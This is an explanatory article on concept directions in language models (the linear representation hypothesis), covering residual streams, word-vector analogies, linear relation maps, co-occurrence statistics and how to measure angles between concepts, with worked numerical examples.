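# Concept directions in language models: whether internal representations can be combined and edited, and whether that improves predictions

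## What a language model's activations are, and what it means to call a concept a direction

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since at least 2013, researchers have reported that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of such numbers. A gender direction, for example, would be a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's output from "king" toward "queen" when added to an activation. If many concepts worked this way, people could read, combine and change them with simple arithmetic. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Most work that uses the phrase is recent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025 in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

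### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the token occurs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) likens the embedding to a basic definition that ignores context. The embedding is enough for simple guesses, such as "pie" after "apple".

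The model adds context through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the model can use nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" to determine that "bank" means the side of a river. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

Neither part replaces the list of numbers it receives. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions as follows, where h(ℓ) is the running total after layer ℓ:

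h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

These equations leave out normalization, which rescales the numbers before each part uses them. They imply that the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, so a 40-layer model that reads 1,000 tokens produces 40,000 activations. Each contains a few hundred numbers in a small model and may contain tens of thousands in a large one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 4,096 dimensions. This model runs four residual streams in parallel, so describing the residual stream as a single running total is a simplification for at least some current models.

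There is no reason to expect each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream to stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match, which would change the individual coordinates but leave the model's behavior exactly as it was. Researchers therefore look for directions in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so a single number can carry a meaning of its own.

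### Vectors, projections and subspaces

A list of n numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of n dimensions. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The dot product a · b is positive when the two vectors point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal). The length of a vector, |a|, is the square root of a · a. Dividing a · b by |b| gives the projection of a onto b, which is how far a extends in the direction of b. Dividing a · b by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths.

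The activation (2, 0.5) and the direction (0, 1) have a dot product of 0.5. Because the direction has length 1, the projection of the activation onto it is also 0.5. The activation has a length of about 2.06, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.24. These calculations use the ordinary dot product, but researchers disagree about whether that is the right way to measure angles between concepts.

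A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding some chosen vectors. One vector generates a line through the origin, and two that do not lie on the same line generate a plane. Subspaces let many parts of a model share one residual stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head (one of several units in the attention part) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without disturbing each other. What a head writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. They also saw hints of such removal in MLP neurons that seem to read a vector from the stream and add back its negative. The subspaces cannot all be separate if, as many researchers believe, models store more concepts than they have dimensions.

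Calling a concept a direction means that the length of its vector is chosen by convention, but flipping the vector's sign changes the direction. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, 3) give the same direction. If they point toward "male", then (0, −1) points toward "female".

### How the last activation becomes a prediction

After the final layer, the model compares the activation with one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is that token's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. With h for the final activation and u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, the probability of y is

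P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

A model with two dimensions and three tokens shows how this works. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "king", (1, −1) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "table", and its final activation is (2, 0.5). The score of "king" is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the score of "queen" is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Subtracting (0, 1) from the activation gives (2, −0.5).

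| Token | Unembedding vector | Score at (2, 0.5) | Probability | Score at (2, −0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 72.5% | 1.5 | 26.7% |
| queen | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 26.7% | 2.5 | 72.5% |
| table | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.8% | −2 | 0.8% |

The edit lowers "king" from about 73% to about 27% of the combined probability of "king" and "queen". The score of "table" does not change, because its unembedding vector has a zero in the second coordinate. Its probability also stays the same, but only because "king" and "queen" swap scores, which leaves the softmax total unchanged. Adding (0, 1) instead would raise that total and lower the probability of "table" to about 0.4%. In this example, the first coordinate represents something like royalty and the second represents gender, and a person can change one without changing the other.

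The same direction also serves as a measuring instrument. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the common denominator cancels, and the logarithm of what remains is a difference of scores:

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = h · u(king) − h · u(queen) = h · (u(king) − u(queen))

The difference of the two unembedding vectors is (0, 2). Its dot product with the activation (2, 0.5) gives log-odds of 1, or odds of e to 1, which is the 73% probability found above. Adding a vector d to the activation changes the log-odds by d · (0, 2), so subtracting (0, 1) lowers them by 2, from 1 to −1. Adding (1, 0) doesn't change them because it raises both scores equally.

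Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem about concepts. If "king" minus "queen", "man" minus "woman" and the differences for all other pairs that differ only in gender point in the same direction, then that direction gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. For example, if the French words "roi" and "reine" had the vectors (0.8, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.5), their difference would be (0, 1), half as long as the English one. The log-odds at (2, 0.5) would then be 0.5, and "roi" would have about 62% of the pair's probability. Whether real models satisfy the theorem's premise is an empirical question, and the first evidence came from analogies between word vectors.

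### Why the middle of the model is harder

The formula for log-odds is exact only at the last step, and many of the edits that interest researchers happen much earlier. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* briefly explains why an early edit has effects beyond the vector it adds. The final activation is the sum of what all the layers have added, so a vector added at layer 10 is still one term in it. But each later layer computes its addition from the stream it receives, so the edit also changes the later terms. The MLPs and normalization steps respond nonlinearly to the changed stream, and attention may draw different information from other positions.

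The logit lens raises the same difficulty. This technique applies the unembedding vectors to activations from the middle layers, as if the model had stopped early. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", Northeastern University's course page on the method lists the top words at successive depths as "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". This may show a prediction taking shape, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that a middle layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer does. The note's advice to judge such methods by their results applies equally to edits. Training may well favor functions for which additive changes carry through neatly, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

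### The hypothesis, strong and weak

Barez and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis as two claims. The projection of an activation onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's behavior to match. Park and colleagues distinguish a third claim, that the differences between paired examples such as "king" and "queen" lie along a common line. They note that it is not clear in advance how the three claims relate. All three hold in the two-dimensional example, but that example has only a last layer, and good vectors for it were easy to choose.

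Researchers also define "concept" differently. Park and colleagues count anything that can vary in isolation, such as the language of a sentence, which can change from English to French while the meaning stays the same. Barez and colleagues include any distinct, reusable unit of information, even if people have no name for it. What a larger projection means also depends on the concept. Beckmann and Queloz observe that for a property with degrees, such as redness, the projection may track the degree, while for an entity such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it is better understood as how relevant the text makes the bridge to the next token.

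How many concepts does the hypothesis cover? Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew the distinction that most later writers use in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). On the strong version, all the concepts that a network uses are directions. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + …

in which each v is a concept direction and each α says how strongly that concept is present. If every direction also had a meaning that people could grasp, a long enough catalog of directions would describe the model completely. On the weak version, some concepts are directions and others may take another form.

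Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong version much more speculative. One argument against the strong version is that a network may have knowledge without storing it as a separate item. For example, it might move chess knights correctly because many small circuits and rules of thumb together produce legal moves, with no vector that represents the rule. Finding many concept directions is not evidence against this possibility, because researchers who look only for directions would miss knowledge that takes another form. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that its title should have said "is wrong". Lee and colleagues also list several direct counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle.

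The weak version holds only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, because whenever a concept turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". Smith later described it as the claim that one can often find networks representing things with a linear direction. This is true, but it gives little basis for predicting whether another concept will be a direction. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems fair but leaves open which settings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that researchers must state separately.

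### Formation, use and a claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to not separating formation from use. A concept has formed once it can be linearly decoded from the activations, and it is used if the model's later computation depends on it.

A model can form a concept without using it. Suppose the activation in the earlier example has a third coordinate, which is 1 when the text comes from a newspaper and 0 otherwise, and every unembedding vector has a zero there. Anyone could tell without error from the final activation whether the text came from a newspaper, but changing the coordinate would not alter any score, so the model does not use the concept at this point. Successfully reading a concept from an activation is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters to the output.

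A related mistake is to check an edit with the same direction that produced it. If a researcher adds α times the concept direction v to an activation, the activation's dot product with v rises by α|v|², and it would do so even if v were a random vector. Only a change in the model's output is evidence that the model uses the direction.

Lee and colleagues make the hypothesis testable by requiring researchers to fix the model, the location within it, the concept and the dataset in advance. A representation passes their test for formation if some linear function of the activation, with matrix W and offset b, predicts the concept's value with an average error no greater than a stated tolerance ε. Their test for use applies a specified intervention to a representation that has passed. The model uses the representation if its output then changes as it would have if the concept itself had been different.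 The researcher still chooses the tolerance, and a generous one will let almost any concept pass, but readers can object to the choice because it is stated.

Each of the four conditions can change the answer:

- **Model.** A result about one model need not hold for the next, which has different training data and often a different design. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe does not change while researchers collect their evidence.
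- **Location.** The main theorems, including that of Park and colleagues, concern the last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective edits in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.
- **Concept.** Studies of "gender" have examined the step from "king" to "queen" and also stereotypes in sentences about nurses. A direction for the one is no evidence of a direction for the other.
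- **Dataset.** The same word vectors can do well on one set of analogy questions and badly on a larger set.

Most published work does not meet this standard. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis, and the largest group uses it to justify linear tools without testing it. The observations in these papers remain valid, but they do not show that a nonlinear tool would have found less.

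### What remains to be asked

Experiments can address four questions about concept directions. Can a person read a given concept from the activations with a linear function? Does the model use the information this function extracts? Do edits along concept directions add and scale, so that two edits made together have the sum of their separate effects, and doubling an edit's strength doubles its effect? And do edits make a model's answers more accurate? A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. A model may use a concept even though doubling the strength of an edit to it does not double the effect, and an edit may change answers reliably without making them more accurate.

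"Improving predictions" has two senses here. The first concerns the model's own computation. Training penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the token that comes next, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that this pressure explains why concepts form. Training will teach a model to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if doing so helps it predict the text that follows. In this sense, concept directions improve predictions whenever the model uses them to predict text more accurately, even if nobody knows the directions exist.

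In the other sense, a person changes the activations of a trained model to try to make its answers more accurate. This is harder. Subtracting (0, 1) in the example above improves the prediction if the sentence was about Elizabeth II but makes it worse if the sentence was about Charles III. The edit helps overall only if it corrects more answers than it breaks, or if the person can tell beforehand which sentences need it.

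## Adding and subtracting word vectors, and why it works

The first evidence for concept directions came from models much simpler than transformers. Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, learns one fixed vector for each word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the version called skip-gram, which learns to predict the words up to ten places before and after a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

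*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to that of "queen". It also reported that other relations have a characteristic offset, meaning a difference vector that many pairs of words share. These offsets appeared even though the training used no labels for gender or tense.

### The analogy test

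Mikolov and colleagues turned this observation into a test. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", one computes

x = v(biggest) − v(big) + v(small)

and takes the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with x. If the answer is "smallest", the four words form an approximate parallelogram. The test had 8,869 semantic questions, about matters such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, about matters such as plurals and past tenses. Only the exact word counted as correct, so a synonym was a mistake. With 640 dimensions, skip-gram vectors answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones. Vectors from an older recurrent network managed 9% and 36%. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would have scored almost nothing.

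The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of questions suggests, because the researchers made the questions by combining far fewer pairs. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 American cities and their states.

A more serious problem is that the search excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose that "king" is (4, 1), "queen" is (4, 0.5), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (0.1, 0.3). The step from "king" to "queen" is (0, −0.5), which points roughly the opposite way, so the two pairs share no gender direction. Adding the "man" to "woman" step to "king" gives (4.1, 1.3). The nearest word is "king" itself, about 4 degrees away, but it is excluded. "Queen" is about 10 degrees away, and if every other word is farther off, the test still records a correct answer.

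Linzen (2016) made this criticism more generally in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, arguing that the score depends both on whether offsets are consistent and on whether the right answer was already a close neighbor of the third word. He proposed simple baselines to separate the two. In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on how similar the vectors are to begin with. They argued against using offsets as a model of linguistic relations at all.

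Accuracy also depends on which analogy questions are used. GloVe, another set of word vectors, built from counts of which words occur together, scored 75% on early analogy questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger test called BATS, on which GloVe's accuracy was below 30%, as Lee and colleagues point out.

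Despite these criticisms, the parallelogram pattern in word vectors is real but weak, and it is stronger for some relations than for others. The vector differences within matched word pairs are more nearly parallel than those within unmatched pairs, but the typical angle between two matched differences is still closer to a right angle than to zero.

### The same arithmetic inside a large model

A large language model has no single vector for "Athens", because the activation depends on the context and the layer. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) worked around this by giving Meta's Llama-2-7b each place name after the same prefix, "She travelled to", and keeping the activation at the name's last token. They then tested whether, for example, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing". With raw activations, the result was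 closest to the correct capital 47% of the time.

The researchers suspected that information unrelated to meaning was getting in the way. An activation for "boat" also encodes that the word is lowercase, starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". To filter this out, they used attention heads they had identified in earlier work. Some heads copy the exact tokens of earlier text, while others, which they call concept induction heads, copy the meanings of words.

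What a head copies is a linear function of the activation it reads. Its weights include a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and multiplying an activation by OV gives what the head would add to the residual stream after reading it. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 heads that copied meanings most strongly:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

Multiplying every activation by L raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. This was about as good as the model's own answers when it was given five worked examples and asked for the capital.

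Multiplying by L changes which vectors count as close, but not the arithmetic itself. Because L is linear, transforming three vectors and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and transforming the sum. But if "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" differs from "Beijing" mainly in directions that record spelling, L shrinks the difference. The experiment therefore gives a practical reason to ask how to measure distances between concepts.

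The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that remain after multiplication by it. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128 in this model, but the sum over 80 heads has the full rank of 4,096, so L does not discard any direction, though it stretches some far more than others. Feucht and colleagues split L into 4,096 independent directions, each with its own stretch factor, and set all but the largest 256 factors to zero. Accuracy did not fall, so the information needed for these analogies in effect fits into a sixteenth of the model's dimensions. A difference along a weakly stretched direction adds little to the distance between two transformed activations, so removing it rarely changes which word is nearest.

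The same method works well for analogies about spelling when it uses token-copying heads. "Coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing", and accuracy on such pairs rises from around 30% to around 80%. Analogies with plural nouns work in either subspace, but those with plural verbs work only in the token subspace, possibly because a verb's ending has little to do with its meaning.

Other relations cannot form parallelograms in any subspace. If "opposite" were an offset, the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back:

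v(impossible) − v(possible) = v(possible) − v(impossible)

Adding the same vector can turn a word into its opposite, and the opposite back into the word, only if the two words have the same vector. Taking the opposite twice returns the original word, whereas adding a nonzero vector twice moves twice as far from it. Pairs such as "likely" and "unlikely" could still share a direction for negation if every pair ran from the plain word to the negated one. Relations that map many words to one answer, such as a word's first letter, have a related problem. "Remember" and "run" both start with R, but adding the same vector to their two different vectors cannot give the same result.

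The 80% is not comparable with the 2013 scores. Feucht and colleagues made the search easier by considering only the words in each task, but they kept the question's own words as candidates, and many of the wrong answers were those words. They also did the arithmetic outside the model, so the result shows that the structure has formed but not that the model uses it. They cite a 2023 study of GPT-2 Medium by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence of use. In that model, late MLP layers produce a vector that changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw" when added to the activation. Feucht and colleagues speculate that this may be the same vector as "Athens" minus "Greece".

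### Relations as linear maps

An offset is the simplest linear relation, object = subject + b. A more flexible form first multiplies the subject's activation s by a matrix W:

o ≈ Ws + b

If two musicians both play the trumpet, the matrix W can remove the differences between their vectors and map both to the same point. An offset cannot, because adding the same vector to both leaves the difference between them unchanged.

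Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the activation at the end of the name in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers approximated the many nonlinear steps between s and o with the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They averaged the Jacobian over eight examples of a relation to get W, and chose b so that the map fitted those examples. The resulting map underestimated how much o changes, which they attributed to normalization, so they multiplied W by a constant greater than 1.

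They measured a map's faithfulness by how often it gave the same next token as the full model on new subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. A plain offset did worse in every category of relation, and so did a map applied to the initial embedding instead of the middle layer. The second comparison suggests that the early layers gather facts about Miles Davis into the activation and that later computation extracts them almost linearly. For some relations, such as the one from a company to its chief executive, they found no faithful map even though the model often answered correctly.

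The researchers also ran the map backwards. They calculated what change to the activation for Miles Davis should produce "guitar", made the change, and checked whether the model's answer changed to "guitar". The success rate of such edits, which they call causality, tests whether the model uses the information the map captures.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether the training text could explain why some relations have linear maps and others do not. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object appeared together in about 2 trillion tokens. Across relations and stages of training, the average count correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts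 of objects alone.

Edits through a relation's linear map typically succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in that relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached that count early or late in training made little difference. Countries and their largest cities easily passed the threshold, but stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, did not. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, yet edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can therefore answer questions about a relation fairly accurately even when no single linear map accounts for its answers.

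Frequency is only part of the explanation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Linear maps matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They then tried to predict these figures without mentioning the relation. They gave the model prompts such as "France is known for", used Jacobians from other entities of the same type to read out what the subject's activation made likely, and noted how high the answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how often the linear map matched the model's answer. They interpret this to mean that a relation looks linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

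The exceptions show a weakness in the measure. Maps from first names to gender were more faithful than the ranking predicted, since there are only two possible answers. Maps to a person's university also did better than predicted, but for 54 of 91 people the model's first token was just "University", which a map can match without using any information about the person. Maps to fathers, mothers and chief executives, which have hundreds of possible answers and almost no repeats, did worse. So some of the difference between "linear" and "nonlinear" relations comes from how hard the question is. The two studies are consistent if frequent pairing in the training text makes an answer prominent, but both rest on correlations.

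### How ratios of probabilities become differences of vectors

The oldest explanation of the parallelogram starts from word counts. The invented figures below show how often three context words appear in a sample of 1,000 words taken from near each of four nouns.

| Context word | near "man" | near "woman" | near "king" | near "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| she | 8 | 32 | 5 | 20 |
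| crown | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |

"He" is four times as common near "man" as near "woman", and also four times as common near "king" as near "queen". For "she" both ratios are one to four, and for "crown" both are one to one. Subtracting the raw counts doesn't solve the analogy: for "he", king − man + woman gives 32 − 40 + 10 = 2, when the count for "queen" is 8. But logarithms turn ratios into differences, and with them the same sum is exact:

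log 32 − log 40 + log 10 = log (32 × 10 / 40) = log 8

The other two rows work the same way. If each noun's vector were its column of logarithms, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would equal "queen".

Word2vec's vectors are much shorter than a list of every context word, but they approximate the same information. As *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training word2vec amounts to factorizing a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). The PMI of words i and j is

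PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Factorizing the table means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries. For any word x, the overall frequency of x then cancels:

(v(king) − v(queen)) · v(x) = PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [P(x | king) / P(x | queen)]

If the last ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" for every x, then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with every word vector. When the word vectors span the whole space, this means the two differences are equal, so the parallelogram is exact.

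The argument relies on the ratios matching for every word and on the vectors having enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, but neither condition quite holds. For example, "bee" is far more common near "queen" than near "king", but there is no such difference between "woman" and "man". *Analogies Explained* (2019) gave a rigorous version of the proof with explicit terms for the resulting errors.

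Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* why the ratios should match and why short vectors are enough. In their model, a word is a list of d binary attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not, and each attribute independently affects which other words the word occurs with. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute, so changing a word's gender changes only one term. The PMI table has rank at most d + 1, so vectors with d + 1 dimensions reproduce it, and every analogy holds exactly.

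The logarithm matters in practice because, without it, the table also contains components for products of attributes, such as being both royal and feminine. Vectors with more dimensions include these components, which distort the parallelograms. With text from Wikipedia, vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built without them, and their accuracy leveled off as the researchers added dimensions.

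The model also explains why analogies survive even after researchers remove from the data every co-occurrence of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The gender direction depends on how all the words relate to one another, so losing a few entries hardly changes it. The result also held when the researchers added noise or kept only 15% of the possible words. The model's most important assumption is independence, but some associations, such as the link between queens and bees, come from neither royalty nor femininity. To the extent that language is full of such links, offsets will be only roughly parallel.

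### Hierarchies from the same statistics

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the approach from pairs that differ in one attribute to categories such as "bird" and "animal". They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of "is a" relations, and confirmed that words closer together in the tree tend to occur together more often. They then assumed that a normalized measure of co-occurrence, close to PMI, is positive, depends only on distance in the tree, and falls as that distance grows.

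For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance). It gives a value of about 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart via "animal", and about 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart via "organism". If the table includes only "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", its eigenvalues measure how strongly the resulting vectors vary along each contrast. The broad contrast between plants and animals is the strongest, at about 2.11, while the contrasts between bird and fish and between flower and tree are each about 1.80.

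The strongest splits separate the broadest groups, and weaker ones separate finer groups. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds in general for regular trees with two branches at every point. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

Park and colleagues had earlier explained the geometry of hierarchies by what it allows a model to do, such as turning a bird into a fish without making it less of an animal. Nava and Wyart's result weakens that explanation, because pairwise word statistics alone can produce a neat geometry of categories. Finding such a geometry is therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

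### Why next-token prediction has a similar effect

Language models learn from whole contexts, not from a table of word pairs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains linear structure in this setting with a simplified picture of language, in which each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

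Their first argument resembles the one about word counts. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts. The log-odds formula for the last layer then implies that the unembedding differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with the activation for each of those contexts. The two differences must therefore be equal, except in directions orthogonal to all of those activations.

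Equal odds is a strong assumption, because text about rulers mentions more kings than queens, and the ratio of men to women in other text is different. The paper's second argument, its main contribution, drops this assumption and relies on how training works. When a text has already established that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart.

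A case with two dimensions shows why this makes the differences parallel. Let (1, 1) be the activation for a female context and (−1, 1) the activation for a male one, and let (x, y) be the unembedding vector of a female word minus that of its male counterpart. In the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues analyze, each pair contributes

exp(−(x + y)) + exp(−x + y) = exp(−x) × (exp(y) + exp(−y))

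Increasing x without limit and bringing y to zero reduces this. Suppose the difference between "queen" and "king" starts at (0, 2) and the difference between "woman" and "man" starts at (0, −1), in the opposite direction. If training proceeds in very small steps, then by the time x reaches 5 the two are at about (5, 0.02) and (5, −0.01), which are almost parallel. Neither influenced the other. They aligned because both had to separate the same two contexts, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that reduces the loss, tends toward the direction that separates those contexts by the widest margin.

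The theorem covers the general case, but it holds the context activations fixed and includes only contexts that determine the one concept in question. Jiang and colleagues still found linear structure in simulations without these restrictions, even when they generated the relationships among the concepts at random. Like Park and colleagues' theorem, the analysis covers only the last layer.

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that each token correspond to exactly one combination of concepts. They conclude that the final activation is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of the possible combinations of concepts, given the text so far. On this account, moving along a concept direction changes how probable the concept is given the text. They assume that the model has learned the true probabilities, that its unembedding vectors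 are varied enough to span the space, that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts don't differ too sharply between the tokens being compared.

### How directions align during training

Jiang and colleagues prove that the alignment becomes perfect in the limit of training. In real networks it usually remains imperfect, and it sometimes rises and then falls. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived exact formulas for the whole course of training in a very small case. Their network's inputs are objects that are red or blue and square or circular. They measure the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors: red square minus red circle, and blue square minus blue circle. A cosine of 1 means the network has a single direction for shape, whatever the color.

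What prevents this is information that depends on a combination of shape and color and is not the sum of a shape part and a color part. The association of queens with bees is an example of the same kind in language. Let r be the strength of this combined part divided by the strength of the shape part in the inputs, and let t be the same ratio in the outputs that the network has to produce. After training, the cosine is

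(1 − √(rt)) / (1 + √(rt))

With r = 0.25, the differences in the raw inputs have a cosine of 0.6. If t is 0.04, training raises the cosine to about 0.82. When the task is to identify shape and color separately, t is zero and the cosine reaches 1, no matter how mixed the inputs were. Deeper networks align the differences better, and the scale of the initial weights determines how high the cosine gets during training.

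The exact formulas rely on several assumptions: two concepts, symmetric data, a network with no nonlinear steps, squared error in place of softmax, and a last layer that is always optimal for the current activations. Yang and colleagues then allowed nonlinear steps. They proved that, for two common nonlinear functions, alignment is weaker after the function than just before it. Alignment also weakened in this way in two large models, Google's Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. Removing the nonlinear step from these models improved alignment and helped a linear classifier trained in one context work in another.

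## How angles and distances between concepts should be measured

Cosines and distances between word vectors normally use the ordinary dot product. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues pointed out that a language model's predictions give no reason to prefer it. The probabilities depend only on dot products between an activation h and the unembedding vectors u. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves all of these dot products unchanged:

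(A⁻ᵀh) · (Au) = h · u

In the earlier example with three tokens, "king" has the unembedding vector (1, 1) and "queen" has (1, −1), so the two are orthogonal. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate of every unembedding vector, so that A⁻ᵀ halves the first coordinate of every activation. The word vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 and each has length √5, so their cosine is now 0.6 and the angle between them has fallen from 90 degrees to about 53. The activation (2, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5), and the scores of "king", "queen" and "table" are still 2.5, 1.5 and −2, so every probability is unchanged even though the angle is different.

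Other choices of A can produce any angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding vector can also change the angles, but it leaves the probabilities the same because it changes every score by the same amount. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for all these versions.

Parallel differences stay parallel in every version, and the dot product of an activation with "king" minus "queen" stays the same, so the theorem about log-odds still holds. But whether two concepts are orthogonal, similar or far apart depends on the version.

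### Measuring a concept and editing it can take different vectors

A vector can represent gender in three senses. In the subspace sense, it is the direction that matched word pairs share. In the measurement sense, it gives the log-odds. In the intervention sense, adding it changes those log-odds without changing other concepts.

"Other concepts" here means those that can vary freely alongside gender, which Park and colleagues call causally separable from it. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because the same word cannot undergo both changes at once.

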